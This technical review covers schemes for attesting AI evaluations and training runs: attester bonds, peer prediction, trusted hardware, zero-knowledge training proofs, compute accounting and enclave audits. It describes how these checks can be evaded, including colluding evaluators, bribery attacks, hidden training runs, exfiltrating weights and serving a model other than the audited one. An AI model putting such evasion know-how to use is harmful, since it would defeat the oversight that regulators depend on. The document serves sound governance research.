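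Spreading the decision over many small attesters can make bribery cheaper. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies attackers who bribe the people who maintain a blockchain. When there are many maintainers, each one's choice barely changes the chance that the attack succeeds, and others bear most of the damage if it does, so each will accept a small bribe. Penalizing every provably false signature, whether or not the quorum was reached, restores some personal risk for each attester.

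Penalties can also be too harsh. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulated auditors who paid a fine each time they disagreed with the majority of their committee. Auditors who were right only 65% of the time still made a profit under a mild fine, but when the fine was well over twice as large, even those who were right 80% of the time lost money over 600 rounds. Useful but imperfect evaluators would leave such a scheme or avoid difficult cases. Sun and colleagues warn that evaluators may prefer to refuse if only false passes carry a penalty. No bond protects against a developer who can deceive the evaluators, because that developer doesn't need to bribe them.

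### A bond on the developer

Chandra and colleagues require the company that deploys the agent to deposit the bond before each period. The company forfeits the whole bond if the gate opens, the agent runs, and an adjudicator finds that the agent caused harm. The money goes to victims who had contributed currency towards halting the agent, for example in proportion to the harm each suffered. Victims who had supported the agent or taken no part get nothing from the bond.

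In return, the deployer receives a safe harbour, a legal cap on its liability. If hardware records confirm that the agent stayed within its authorised limits, the deployer can lose no more than the bond. Outside those limits, its liability has no cap. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the cap gives companies a reason to join only where the law would otherwise hold them liable for substantial damages.

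They argue that the bond makes the deployer take expected harm into account, but it does so only up to the size of the bond. If an agent has a 10% chance of causing $30 million of harm and the bond is $5 million, the expected harm is $3 million, but the deployer expects to lose only $500,000. The deployer will run the agent for any profit above that plus the cost of tying up the money. If a certifier has set the safety ceiling too high, the deployer can cause harm without exceeding the ceiling, and its loss is still capped at the bond. The victims bear the rest of the harm, and the certifier has posted no bond.

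A finding of harm can be wrong, so Chandra and colleagues treat it as a claim that others may dispute. Someone proposes a finding, a challenge window opens, and whoever loses there can appeal to a slower, more trusted process. Only the finding that survives triggers payments. Chandra and colleagues also want a halt to start a pause and a review, with a fair hearing for the deployer, because an instant kill switch would invite abuse and deter companies from joining.

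### Scoring reports against outcomes or against each other

A scheme can pay evaluators for accuracy instead of punishing proven lies. This is fairly simple where the truth eventually comes out. An evaluator states the probability that the model will cause a specified kind of incident within a year, and a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities, determines its pay. One such rule deducts the square of the error. An evaluator that believes the risk is 20% expects a deduction of 0.16 if it reports 20% and 0.20 if it reports 0%.

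Chandra and colleagues recommend scoring against outcomes wherever a credible adjudicator can establish them. AI gates often prevent this, because if an evaluator reports a danger and the gate blocks release, nobody finds out whether the model would have caused an incident. Outcomes can be observed only for models that pass, and a rare disaster may come years after the evaluator was paid.

When no outcome is available, peer prediction scores each report against the others. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) illustrates the idea with academic peer review. If a paper is good, several reviewers should like it, so one honest review helps predict another.

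Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other can reward them for hiding danger. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and each evaluator's test is right 80% of the time. Because danger is rare and tests err, an evaluator whose test indicates danger should expect a colleague's test to indicate danger only 38% of the time, so it is more likely to match an honest colleague by reporting "safe". Peer prediction instead converts each report into a forecast of the chance that the colleague will report danger, and scores that forecast. A report of "danger" becomes a forecast of 38%, and "safe" becomes 22%. If the colleague is honest, an evaluator whose test indicated danger expects a deduction of 0.237 for reporting "danger" and 0.265 for reporting "safe".

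If the two evaluators agree to always say "safe", each forecasts a 22% chance that the other will say "danger". The other never does, so each loses only 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 under honesty. Both therefore score better by lying together than by telling the truth, and an evaluator who breaks the agreement to report a danger loses more than one who keeps to it.

Theorists have reduced this problem but not solved it. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, designed a mechanism that pays more for truth than for most forms of coordinated lying. They also proved that, in a large class of mechanisms, telling the truth can never pay strictly more than agreeing to swap the labels, so that "safe" means "dangerous" and vice versa. The mechanism in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable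 Outcomes* (2023) pays nothing when everyone gives the same empty report, so that arrangement is unattractive but still stable.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) shows that honest reporting withstands colluding groups up to a certain size and fails above it. In the peer prediction example, where each report is scored against that of a randomly chosen colleague, two evaluators can gain by always saying "safe" on any panel of up to about 20 members. Few organisations can test frontier models, and they know one another, so peer prediction looks like a weak safeguard here. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that people in laboratory experiments do not always tell the truth under such schemes, even without collusion.

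An outsider can also manipulate a scheme that pays reporters for agreeing, without spending anything. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits the method to Andrew Miller. Suppose a scheme pays 100 to every reporter who sides with the majority. A briber promises 101 to anyone who falsely reports "safe", payable only if "safe" loses. A reporter who says "safe" then gets 100 from the scheme if most others do the same and 101 from the briber if they don't, while a truthful reporter gets at most 100. If everyone reasons this way, "safe" wins and the briber owes nothing. The Ethereum Foundation's *On anti pre revelation games* (2015) describes a defence that raises both the majority's reward and the minority's fine when reporters disagree, which makes it expensive to join a plot that fails. The fine doesn't apply if everyone joins the plot, because there is then no disagreement.

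### What to do when an attestation fails

Since no incentive scheme is reliable, a rule also has to specify what happens after a failure. Under the example rule, a statement is valid for 14 days. Suppose the evaluator signs a genuine pass on 1 March, a thief copies its signing key on 5 March, and the evaluator stops answering on 10 March and discovers the theft on 20 March.

1. The genuine pass expires on 15 March, and nobody has to do anything. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a more gradual version, in which a certified score loses a fixed percentage of its value each day until it drops below the pass mark. Any change to the weights voids the certificate at once, and random re-tests catch faster deterioration. Baxi's scores measure reliability, where higher is better. For a dangerous capability, the score would have to rise with age, or an old test would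 make a model look safer.
2. The licence issuer asks for a new evaluation and gets no reply. The rule should already state how long the issuer waits, which other evaluator it turns to and whether the gate is open in the meantime.
3. When the evaluator reports the theft, the issuer suspends it immediately and accepts nothing with its signature. It does not yet know whether any statement is false, and it can lift the suspension later.
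4. The issuer then revokes the stolen key for good and registers a new one. Licences already issued can stay in use until they expire.
5. Next come the earlier statements. The thief may have signed a pass on 12 March and dated it 4 March, so the date on the document proves nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a tamper-evident log that outside witnesses check. If every valid statement must appear there, the log shows that this one did not exist until 12 March. The issuer withdraws every permission that depended on it and orders new tests. If the cause had been a faulty test, the issuer would also have to re-examine other evaluators who had used it.
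6. Finally, the developer or the evaluator can appeal to someone other than the issuer. A log can settle when a statement appeared, but a dispute over a capability needs the test transcripts and a person who can judge them. Ghanem and Al-Bander require a named human, with authority to withhold it, to sign every audit opinion, so there is somebody to question.

An appeal also depends on knowing what the original evaluator examined. A genuine signed record can cover only half of a test because the test crashed. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record show whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

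### Whether silence should open the gate

The second step leaves open whether the gate stays shut while the issuer waits. If it does, evaluators can block a project by not answering. They could demand money for an answer, or a competitor could pay them to stay silent. Anyone who wants to stop a project also has a reason to attack the evaluators' computers or threaten their staff. An attacker must silence one evaluator if the quorum is 3 of 3, and three if it is 3 of 5.

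With the open default, a developer can keep evaluators from issuing an attestation in time by restricting their access, sending them incomplete files or submitting ten models at once shortly before the deadline.

Suppose, using the invented figures from the start of the section, that the gate opens unless three of five evaluators object in time. A dangerous model then gets through whenever at least three of them err or fail to answer, which happens in 5.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% when the gate stays shut by default. If the developer raises the rate of silence from 10% to 50%, the 5.8% rises to 68%. The same rate of silence at a gate that stays shut by default would block half of all safe models but let no additional dangerous ones through.

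Whether an unnecessary delay or a false pass is worse depends on the action. Delaying a public release, or a training run that would cross a capability threshold, costs money, but a false pass may do permanent damage, so blocking these actions by default when an attestation is missing is much easier to defend. For small extensions of work that has already passed a test, allowing the action by default, with a low limit on compute, would keep a slow evaluator from halting a laboratory's work.

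Rules can also make silence less common by naming substitute evaluators, paying for punctual answers whatever the result, and pausing the deadline while a developer withholds access. If a machine can check the fact, the rules can let the applicant start the check. Sun and colleagues tested this with 64 correct pieces of work for which payment was due. When the operator who normally approved payment was silent, the automatic check approved all 64, and it rejected versions with a substituted input or output. Such a check would suit condition (a) but not condition (b).

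### Challenge windows and actions that cannot be undone

A challenge window lets a gate act on one attester's statement while others look for mistakes. If outside experts have a 5% chance each day of discovering that a particular pass was wrong, they have a 30% chance of finding the mistake within a week and a 79% chance within a month. If the pass released compute for a training run, a successful challenge on day 20 still stops the rest of the run, and the developer can delete or lock away the checkpoint. Releasing a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers is partly reversible, because the developer can withdraw the model but can't undo the harm that users have already done with it.

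Published weights are different because anyone may have downloaded them by day 20, and no ruling can recall the copies. The challenge window would therefore have to close before the release. But outsiders cannot test a model they do not have, and giving the weights to every potential challenger would amount to releasing them. The challengers would have to be a small group with secure access, which makes them additional evaluators with the same shared faults and exposure to bribes. Chandra and colleagues, whose scheme covers only reversible harm, concede that even for such harm, some actions will take effect before a halt can stop them.

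## Prototypes that attest to training runs

A bond or a scoring rule can discipline an attester only if somebody can later find out whether its statement was true. For statements about training, this depends on the evidence that a run leaves behind. A gate might need any of four claims:

- how much compute the run used;
- what data went into it;
- what procedure the developer followed, including the model's architecture, the training code and whether there was a phase of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful outputs);
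- that the developer trained nothing else.

The first three are about a run that the developer has declared, and the last is about everything it has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, makes the same distinction. It also divides undeclared work into unreported use of known data centres and use of data centres that outsiders don't know about.

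### Signed records from the training pipeline

The simplest evidence is a record that the developer's own software signs as it works. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes recording dataset hashes, the training code version, software libraries, settings, chip type, start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. The pipeline signs these claims with Sigstore, an existing system for signing software, and binds them to the hash of the model file. A gate checks the signature before the file enters a company's training or deployment systems, and allows, quarantines or blocks the file.

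In the worked example, a team downloads a model from a public website to train it further. The model is unsigned, and its file format allows hidden code to run when someone loads it. The gate quarantines the file and records what is missing, so that a person can ask for a signature or a safer format.

The signing tools exist, but the gate is still a proposal. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how long the checks take and how often they stop harmless files, but have not yet reported any figures.

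Their design protects a company from strangers who tamper with models. It offers much less protection against a developer that lies, because the developer controls the software that writes the record. The record also lists the type of chip and the running time but not the number of operations, so a regulator could not use it to determine whether condition (a) of the example rule is met. It still has some value, because it commits the developer to a detailed account that an inspector may later contradict.

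### Property cards from trusted hardware

Laminator moves the record-keeping into a TEE, where the developer's other software cannot alter it. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes the system, which he built with colleagues. It produces "property cards", descriptions of a dataset or model that carry the hardware's signature. A measuring program runs inside the TEE, and the processor signs hashes of what went in and what came out:

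1. One TEE reads the training data, calculates a property such as the share of records from each demographic group, and signs the result together with the dataset's hash.
2. Another trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the architecture, the settings and the finished model.
3. Another tests the model and signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test data.

The dataset's hash appears in the first two statements and the model's hash in the last two. A verifier can therefore follow the chain from the data to the score without seeing the data or the weights. Under the example rule, such a chain would show that the checkpoint an evaluator tested came from the declared run.

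In Laminator, a working prototype, attestation added at most 0.32% to the running time of training and at most 2.05% to that of analysing a dataset. However, the models were small classifiers for census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, and they ran on an ordinary processor.

Its 2026 successor, PAL\*M, works with language models of up to 8 billion parameters and uses an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI. Larger datasets usually stay on a disk outside the TEE, where someone could change a file after the TEE has checked it but before the training program reads it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it arrives and combines the hashes into one value that does not depend on the order of the records. With this method, attestation added 5.66% to training time, compared with 0.01% when the dataset fitted into protected memory. Attesting to a property of the dataset added about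 68%, but a developer only has to do this once per dataset.

Neither system counts operations. A verifier could calculate the count from the architecture, data and settings, but only if the developer disclosed them.

Going from one chip to the thousands used in a frontier run is a large step. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia's trusted hardware did not yet support jobs spread over several chips and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. A year later, Ansari (2026) still relied on that account in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 mechanisms, and concluded that TEEs were better suited to small, single-chip checks than to attesting to a whole frontier run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly considers the technology usable today at a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, but expects highly sensitive ones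 to require serious investment in data centre security.

Researchers with physical access have broken commercial TEEs, and a developer that extracted the signing key from its own machines could attest to a run that never happened. Guards and cameras reduce this risk only if they report to someone other than the developer. Without such independent security, a TEE protects the developer from intruders more effectively than it protects a regulator from the developer's false attestations.

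### Receipts that follow the weights

The flexHEG design has a sealed enclosure meant to withstand tampering by a dishonest owner, and its guarantee processor signs receipts that directly show how much compute a training run used.

Petrie and colleagues describe how receipts combine. If three chips contribute 2×10^20, 3×10^20 and 4×10^20 operations to a result, the next receipt can record the total as 9×10^20. A further receipt can keep these details private by recording only that the total is below 10^21, which may be all a regulator needs to know.

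Totaling the operations is difficult because chips share results, so adding their receipts can count the same work more than once. Suppose a result that took 10 operations goes to two chips, each chip performs 5 more, and a third merges their results. The true total is 20, but adding the two receipts of 15 gives 30. In a training run, chips share results at every step, so with two chips, adding receipts would roughly double the count each time. The receipts therefore have to record where each operation came from as well as the number of operations.

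Receipts can also contain hashes of the training data, so that a developer can later show an auditor what data it used. Proving that the developer did not use a certain kind of data is harder, and the straightforward way is to show that all the data came from datasets that someone has already audited. Petrie and colleagues think that receipts could in principle also reveal whether a model went through reinforcement learning, although they doubt that a regulator would learn much from that alone.

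Ansari points out that sending all of a chip's data through a second processor may slow the chip down, and that no published work has addressed by how much. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. The H100 already has counters for its own operations. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them.

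### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs of training has been their cost, which Baker and colleagues put at about 500,000 times the cost of training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argues that this figure applies to older methods and that proofs could add only 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Most of the saving comes from checking random samples of the calculation instead of proving all of it.

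Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to a dataset, a set of initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. The hash has a tree structure, so the developer can later reveal one item and show that it was part of the original commitment.

The genesis proof, which covers only the first training step, connects this commitment to real hardware. An auditor picks random examples from the dataset, the developer performs the full step on them, and a proof shows that the step followed the committed procedure. The developer cannot prepare the answer in advance because the auditor picks the examples after the commitment.

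During training, the developer's chips publish hashes of selected intermediate values at every step. A dishonest developer could invent consistent hashes for a calculation that never took place, so the design adds a device on the network cables, ideally owned by the auditor, that independently hashes the data passing between the servers.

Step proofs then test the record. The auditor chooses a step, a block of numbers within it and some random positions in the block. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation and proves that the values at those positions match the published hashes and that the arithmetic is correct. With 4,605 positions, the probability of missing an error that affects 1% of the block is about 10^-20.

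That tiny probability applies only to a block that the auditor has chosen. If a developer departed from the procedure in 1% of its steps, the auditor would have to test about 460 random steps for a 99% chance of finding one. A single departure in a million steps would almost certainly go unnoticed. Missing so few steps matters little for enforcing a compute limit, but more for detecting a hidden behaviour that someone might insert in a few steps.

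The running policy claims are the part that a gate would use. Before training, the developer commits to a limit such as 10^26 operations. Each step proof carries a counter:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ 10^26

Here f(t) is the number of operations in step t, and F(t) is the total so far. Once the total passes the limit, the developer can no longer produce a valid proof. A gate that required a fresh proof for each licence would therefore have the hard ceiling that condition (a) lacks. The same method could cover a promise to use no reinforcement learning, or to keep the share of data flagged by a public classifier below a stated level. However, the counter starts at zero with the initial weights, so it would omit any earlier run that produced them. The rule would also have to require that the initial weights be random.

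The estimated cost is $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run, and the largest part pays for making every calculation exactly repeatable. Producing the proofs would add a fraction of a percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months (mid-2029) and custom verification chips in six to ten years.

All of this is still a design, with 13 open problems. The riskiest is how to prove that backpropagation, the stage of training that calculates how to adjust each weight, was done correctly. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more. This presumably refers to proofs in the arithmetic that AI chips use, because the paper also describes earlier systems that proved single training steps for larger networks in a simplified arithmetic. If this problem cannot be solved, the protocol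 would need to be redesigned.

The design also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use every parameter in every calculation. It leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and mixtures of experts as increasingly important at the frontier, so the 36 months would not be enough for many current models.

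### Compute accounting and the hidden run

| Method | Compute | Data | Procedure | Nothing else trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed pipeline records | Chip type and running time | Dataset hashes | Code and settings | No |
| Laminator and PAL\*M | By calculation, if the developer discloses the settings | Dataset hash | Architecture and settings | No |
| flexHEG receipts | Operation count | Hashes and quantity | In part | On covered chips, if every workload has a receipt |
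| Zero-knowledge proposal | Running count | Committed dataset | Sampled steps | No |

The last column is mostly empty because a true statement about one run doesn't show how the developer used the rest of its capacity. Suppose the cluster in the example rule has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and training uses 40% of this capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster performs 3.1×10^26 operations. The developer presents a flawless attestation for a run of 9.9×10^25, just under the limit. That run took 29 days, and the remaining 61 are enough for two more of the same size. The attestation is true whether the developer used those days for weather forecasts or for two secret models, and more detail about the declared run would not show which.

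To support the negative claim, a verifier has to subtract everything the developer can explain from the total. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The developer needs evidence for every workload, including failed runs, small experiments and serving models to customers. If 5% of the 90-day total remains unexplained, the gap is about 1.6×10^25 operations, or about 40% of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A training run of that size would exceed the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A hidden run could also continue into the next quarter.

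An accuracy of 95% is therefore not good enough, and even that is hard to reach with measurements taken outside the chips. A verifier can use electricity meters and cameras to count the hours each chip was active. The number of operations per hour is less certain, because a chip may run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the task.

Suppose the developer declares 3.1×10^26 operations of work. The verifier assumes 40% utilization and concludes that the work filled all 90 days. If the developer's engineers have secretly reached 44%, the work took only 82 days, leaving eight days, or 3.1×10^25 operations, for undeclared work.

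Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume the highest realistic efficiency, so that hidden improvements create no spare capacity. However, honest developers that are less efficient can then wrongly appear to be hiding work. If the verifier assumes 50% efficiency, a developer that manages only 40% can explain 72 of its 90 days and appears to have hidden the other 18. As one remedy, they suggest that the verifier help the developer become more efficient, but between rival states this would mean handing over technology.

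Power consumption gives a second estimate, but the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. On the example cluster, an error of that size would be 3×10^24 to 6×10^24 operations. Chips also repeat some calculations because this can be faster than fetching a stored result, so a count based on power will exceed the number of useful operations. A third approach compares actual power use with the pattern that each declared workload should produce. A cheat might defeat it by finishing the declared work in fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern.

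FlexHEG devices would make the accounting more exact and could also sign a statement that they had been idle. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding up the receipts for all workloads and checking that the total matches the data centre's capacity.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead limits what can leave the cluster. All traffic passes through a device that records hashes of it. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. Someone could smuggle out the results of hidden work only in the part of the outputs that the calculation cannot predict.

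Even a small amount of unexplained outgoing traffic can matter. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes. Someone could send them out in a little over nine days at a megabyte per second, or in about 26 years at a kilobyte per second. Somebody would also have to prevent staff from carrying the weights out on a disk.

None of these measurements detects a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a method of recording a cluster's network traffic, explicitly leaves this problem out. To find such data centres, Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Large AI projects employ hundreds of people, any of whom might know something that contradicts a declaration. Baker and colleagues also propose requiring the developer to send many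 employees on routine visits to an office that the verifier has secured, so that a whistleblower's visit does not stand out. Such programmes need little new technology, but nobody can predict how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are.

### Verification between rival states

A regulator that accepts a TEE's signature trusts the chip's manufacturer. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, neither would have a good reason to trust a chip from the other's suppliers. The state under inspection would also worry that the inspector's equipment might copy its models.

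One response is to make hardware that both sides can inspect, which is why Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG designs to be open source. An open design does not prove that a factory followed it, so Baker and colleagues propose taking sample chips apart, scanning their layers and comparing the result with the published design. They list this comparison among the unsolved research problems. The inspectors would also need assurance about the software running on the chips.

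The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends that researchers largely give up on processors that both sides trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no components and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

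The alternative in the working paper is separate verification hardware that can be added to existing data centres. Each side trusts only its own processors, and both inspect the simple parts that connect them:

1. A device on the network cable hashes everything that crosses the boundary of a group of AI servers. Only the hashes go to the verifying state.
2. The operating state keeps the original data and labels what the hashes stand for, for example an answer to a customer.
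3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data to an isolated room in its own facility, and failure to produce it counts as a violation.
4. In that room, each side's computers repeat the calculation and check whether the agreement permits it.
5. If they agree, an agreed minimal result leaves the room over a line that both sides monitor.

Glass splitters copy the light in the cable, so each side can see exactly what the other receives. A splitter can be just two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector with a microscope can check that nothing else is inside.

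Repeating AI calculations requires fast chips, which are too complex for either side to secure fully. The design therefore gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot return that answer without doing the calculation. A much simpler trusted device then compares the two results.

Random checks can deter cheating, as a bond does, without preventing every violation, because a state that wants to cheat and stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. This works only if somebody can prove the violation, and a check may also fail because of a stray cosmic ray or faulty software. The two states would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks, since the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, and the checks will lose their effect if it accepts every excuse.

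The working paper's targets are a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%, and installation in weeks or months. Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models because the chips in a training cluster exchange far more data. The verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or sample connections that carry very heavy traffic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also combines special verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked, but it gives a slower schedule of a few years, and only if governments make a serious effort.

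### Must a repeated calculation match exactly?

AI chips do not always give the same answer twice, which is a problem for every scheme that repeats samples of the work. The chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A chip adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish, and that order can change from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny, but they are enough to make the hashes of the original and repeated work differ.

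Developers can fix the order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips, and their estimate for a frontier run applies the same range to a model almost 60 times as large. But they also report that the backward pass of attention, the part of the calculation that relates the words of a text to one another, runs 23 to 82% slower in exact mode, and that this slowdown grows with the length of the text. In runs that split individual layers across several chips, the existing exact settings lose 64 to 89% of the bandwidth between those chips. The team proposes special software to avoid this loss but has not built it.

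The working paper cites an experiment called Verde as evidence that exact agreement is possible. Verde's designers got identical results from a language model on several kinds of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers. This result does not show how much exact agreement would cost, because much of today's training uses 16-bit numbers for speed and a rival state would want to repeat the samples on chips from its own manufacturers.

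A verifier could instead accept results that are close enough. In proof-of-learning, for example, the developer saves the weights at intervals, and the verifier repeats some stretches of training and compares the results. This avoids the slowdown but leaves a margin that a dishonest developer can exploit. Asokan describes the method as error-prone and not robust, and cites two papers that attack it. Exact repetition looks practical for some ways of organising a training run, but nobody has shown that it is practical at the scale of the largest runs.

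### What is deployable in 2026

Ansari rates the 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. Those a regulator could use today are mostly administrative. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, network use and power for billing, utilities meter whole facilities' electricity, and inspectors can visit data centres without new technology. On-chip metering, TEEs secure enough for governance, flexHEG devices and proofs of training all still need research and development, as do the tamper-resistant enclosures that several of them depend on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a specialist workshop, lists protection against attackers with the resources of a state among the open challenges.

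The deployable methods also have gaps. Billing records cover only one provider and omit a developer's own data centres. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the customers were not trying to hide anything. Ansari found no published study of how often electricity data would lead to false accusations.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic and lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and use, as verifiable today or in the near future. The two assessments are compatible if the developer cooperates. A regulator that wanted to apply condition (a) now could require signed pipeline records, compare them with the provider's bills and electricity meter readings, and send an inspector if the figures disagreed. This would probably expose a developer that understated its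 compute by half, but it would not expose one that hid 5%. Ansari found no independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States.

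## Tests of what an attested evaluation shows

Condition (b) of the example rule concerns what a model can do, which no record of its training can establish. When an evaluator signs a statement that a model passed a test, a relying party must still check whether the evaluator ran this test on this model, whether the test measures the capability well, and whether the tested model is the one now in use. Trusted hardware can establish that a given test ran on a given model and, with more work, that the same model answers customers' queries, but it cannot establish that the test measures the capability well.

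### An audit inside an enclave

Developers don't want auditors to copy their weights, and auditors don't want developers to see the questions and train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which neither side has to trust the other. Both load encrypted files into a TEE, also called an enclave, where the test runs. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the model's users are the relying parties.

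1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement that contains the public key and a hash of the image.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement. The developer then encrypts the model's weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test program and its questions.
3. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code hidden in the model or the test cannot tamper with the rest of the software.
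4. The enclave hashes the weights, and separately the test program with its questions. The hardware signs the two hashes, and the enclave publishes them in a public log with a single overall score.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature ties the score to both hashes, but in their step-by-step listing the enclave signs only the hashes and publishes the score beside them. In a system built exactly as listed, anyone able to alter the message on its way to the log could replace the score without invalidating the signature. Including the score in the signed text would fix this.

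The prototype ran Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summaries of news articles (XSum) and user messages that include attempts to provoke offensive replies (ToxicChat). The model fitted into the enclave only after compression to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model got 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model outside the enclave. Their rates of toxic replies were nearly the same, at 2.4% and 2.6% respectively.

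The enclave ran on an ordinary processor and handled 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. At those speeds, a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics chip, but in their price table this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics chip $0.12, a ratio of about 48. They expect an enclave that includes a graphics chip to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

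Compression can also let a developer deploy a model that exceeds a capability threshold. The protocol allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model if an enclave has signed a statement that it made the copy from the full model. Suppose a rule permits deployment of any model that scores below 55% on the multiple-choice test. The compressed copy passes with 51.4%, and the developer deploys the full model, which would have failed with 58.9%. The 51.4% counts the compressed copy's unreadable answers as wrong. Leaving them out raises the score to 57.4%, so an auditor could sign a pass or a fail for the same answers, depending on the scoring method.

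Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, which also runs the computers. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let each relying party choose which maker's signature to trust. But each additional type of enclave would also hold the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both. Users cannot see the questions, so they also have to trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen a sensible test.

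### Which model answered the query

A developer might pass the audit with one model and serve another. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a second enclave, which answers users' queries. It downloads the audit record from the public log and shuts down if the hash of the weights it receives does not match. With each reply, it returns a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. A user who received a dangerous answer could show a regulator that the audited model had produced it.

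No major commercial service offered this in May 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the review of hardware mechanisms, examined four providers' documentation as of 22 May.

| Provider | Closest feature | Can it prove to an outsider which model answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enclaves for customers' own software | Not through Bedrock, its model service |
| Google | Protected virtual machines with attestation | Not through Vertex AI, its model service |
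| Anthropic | A signature on the model's reasoning | No |
| OpenAI | No documented use of enclaves for answering queries | No |

When a customer sends a piece of reasoning back to Anthropic, a signature lets Anthropic's service confirm that Claude wrote it. Google has a similar feature. Neither feature certifies which weights produced a complete answer. Three of the four companies also offered tools for evaluating models, but none of these tools signed the results.

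Ansari expects attested answering to take two to three years if a regulator demands it, because the hardware exists and providers only need to build it into their products. By the same estimate, a certificate for every output, which would bind the answer to the input, the weights and the enclave, is five to ten years away. In the meantime, a customer who runs an openly published model on a rented protected machine can collect an attestation without the provider's help, but nobody outside the developer can do this for a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

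A relying party can also send the deployed model some test questions and compare its score with the evaluator's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed or misconfigured it. It recommends investigating any substantial departure from published scores. Such a comparison would expose a crude substitution. But a score near 50% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and a developer could retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without changing its general-knowledge score.

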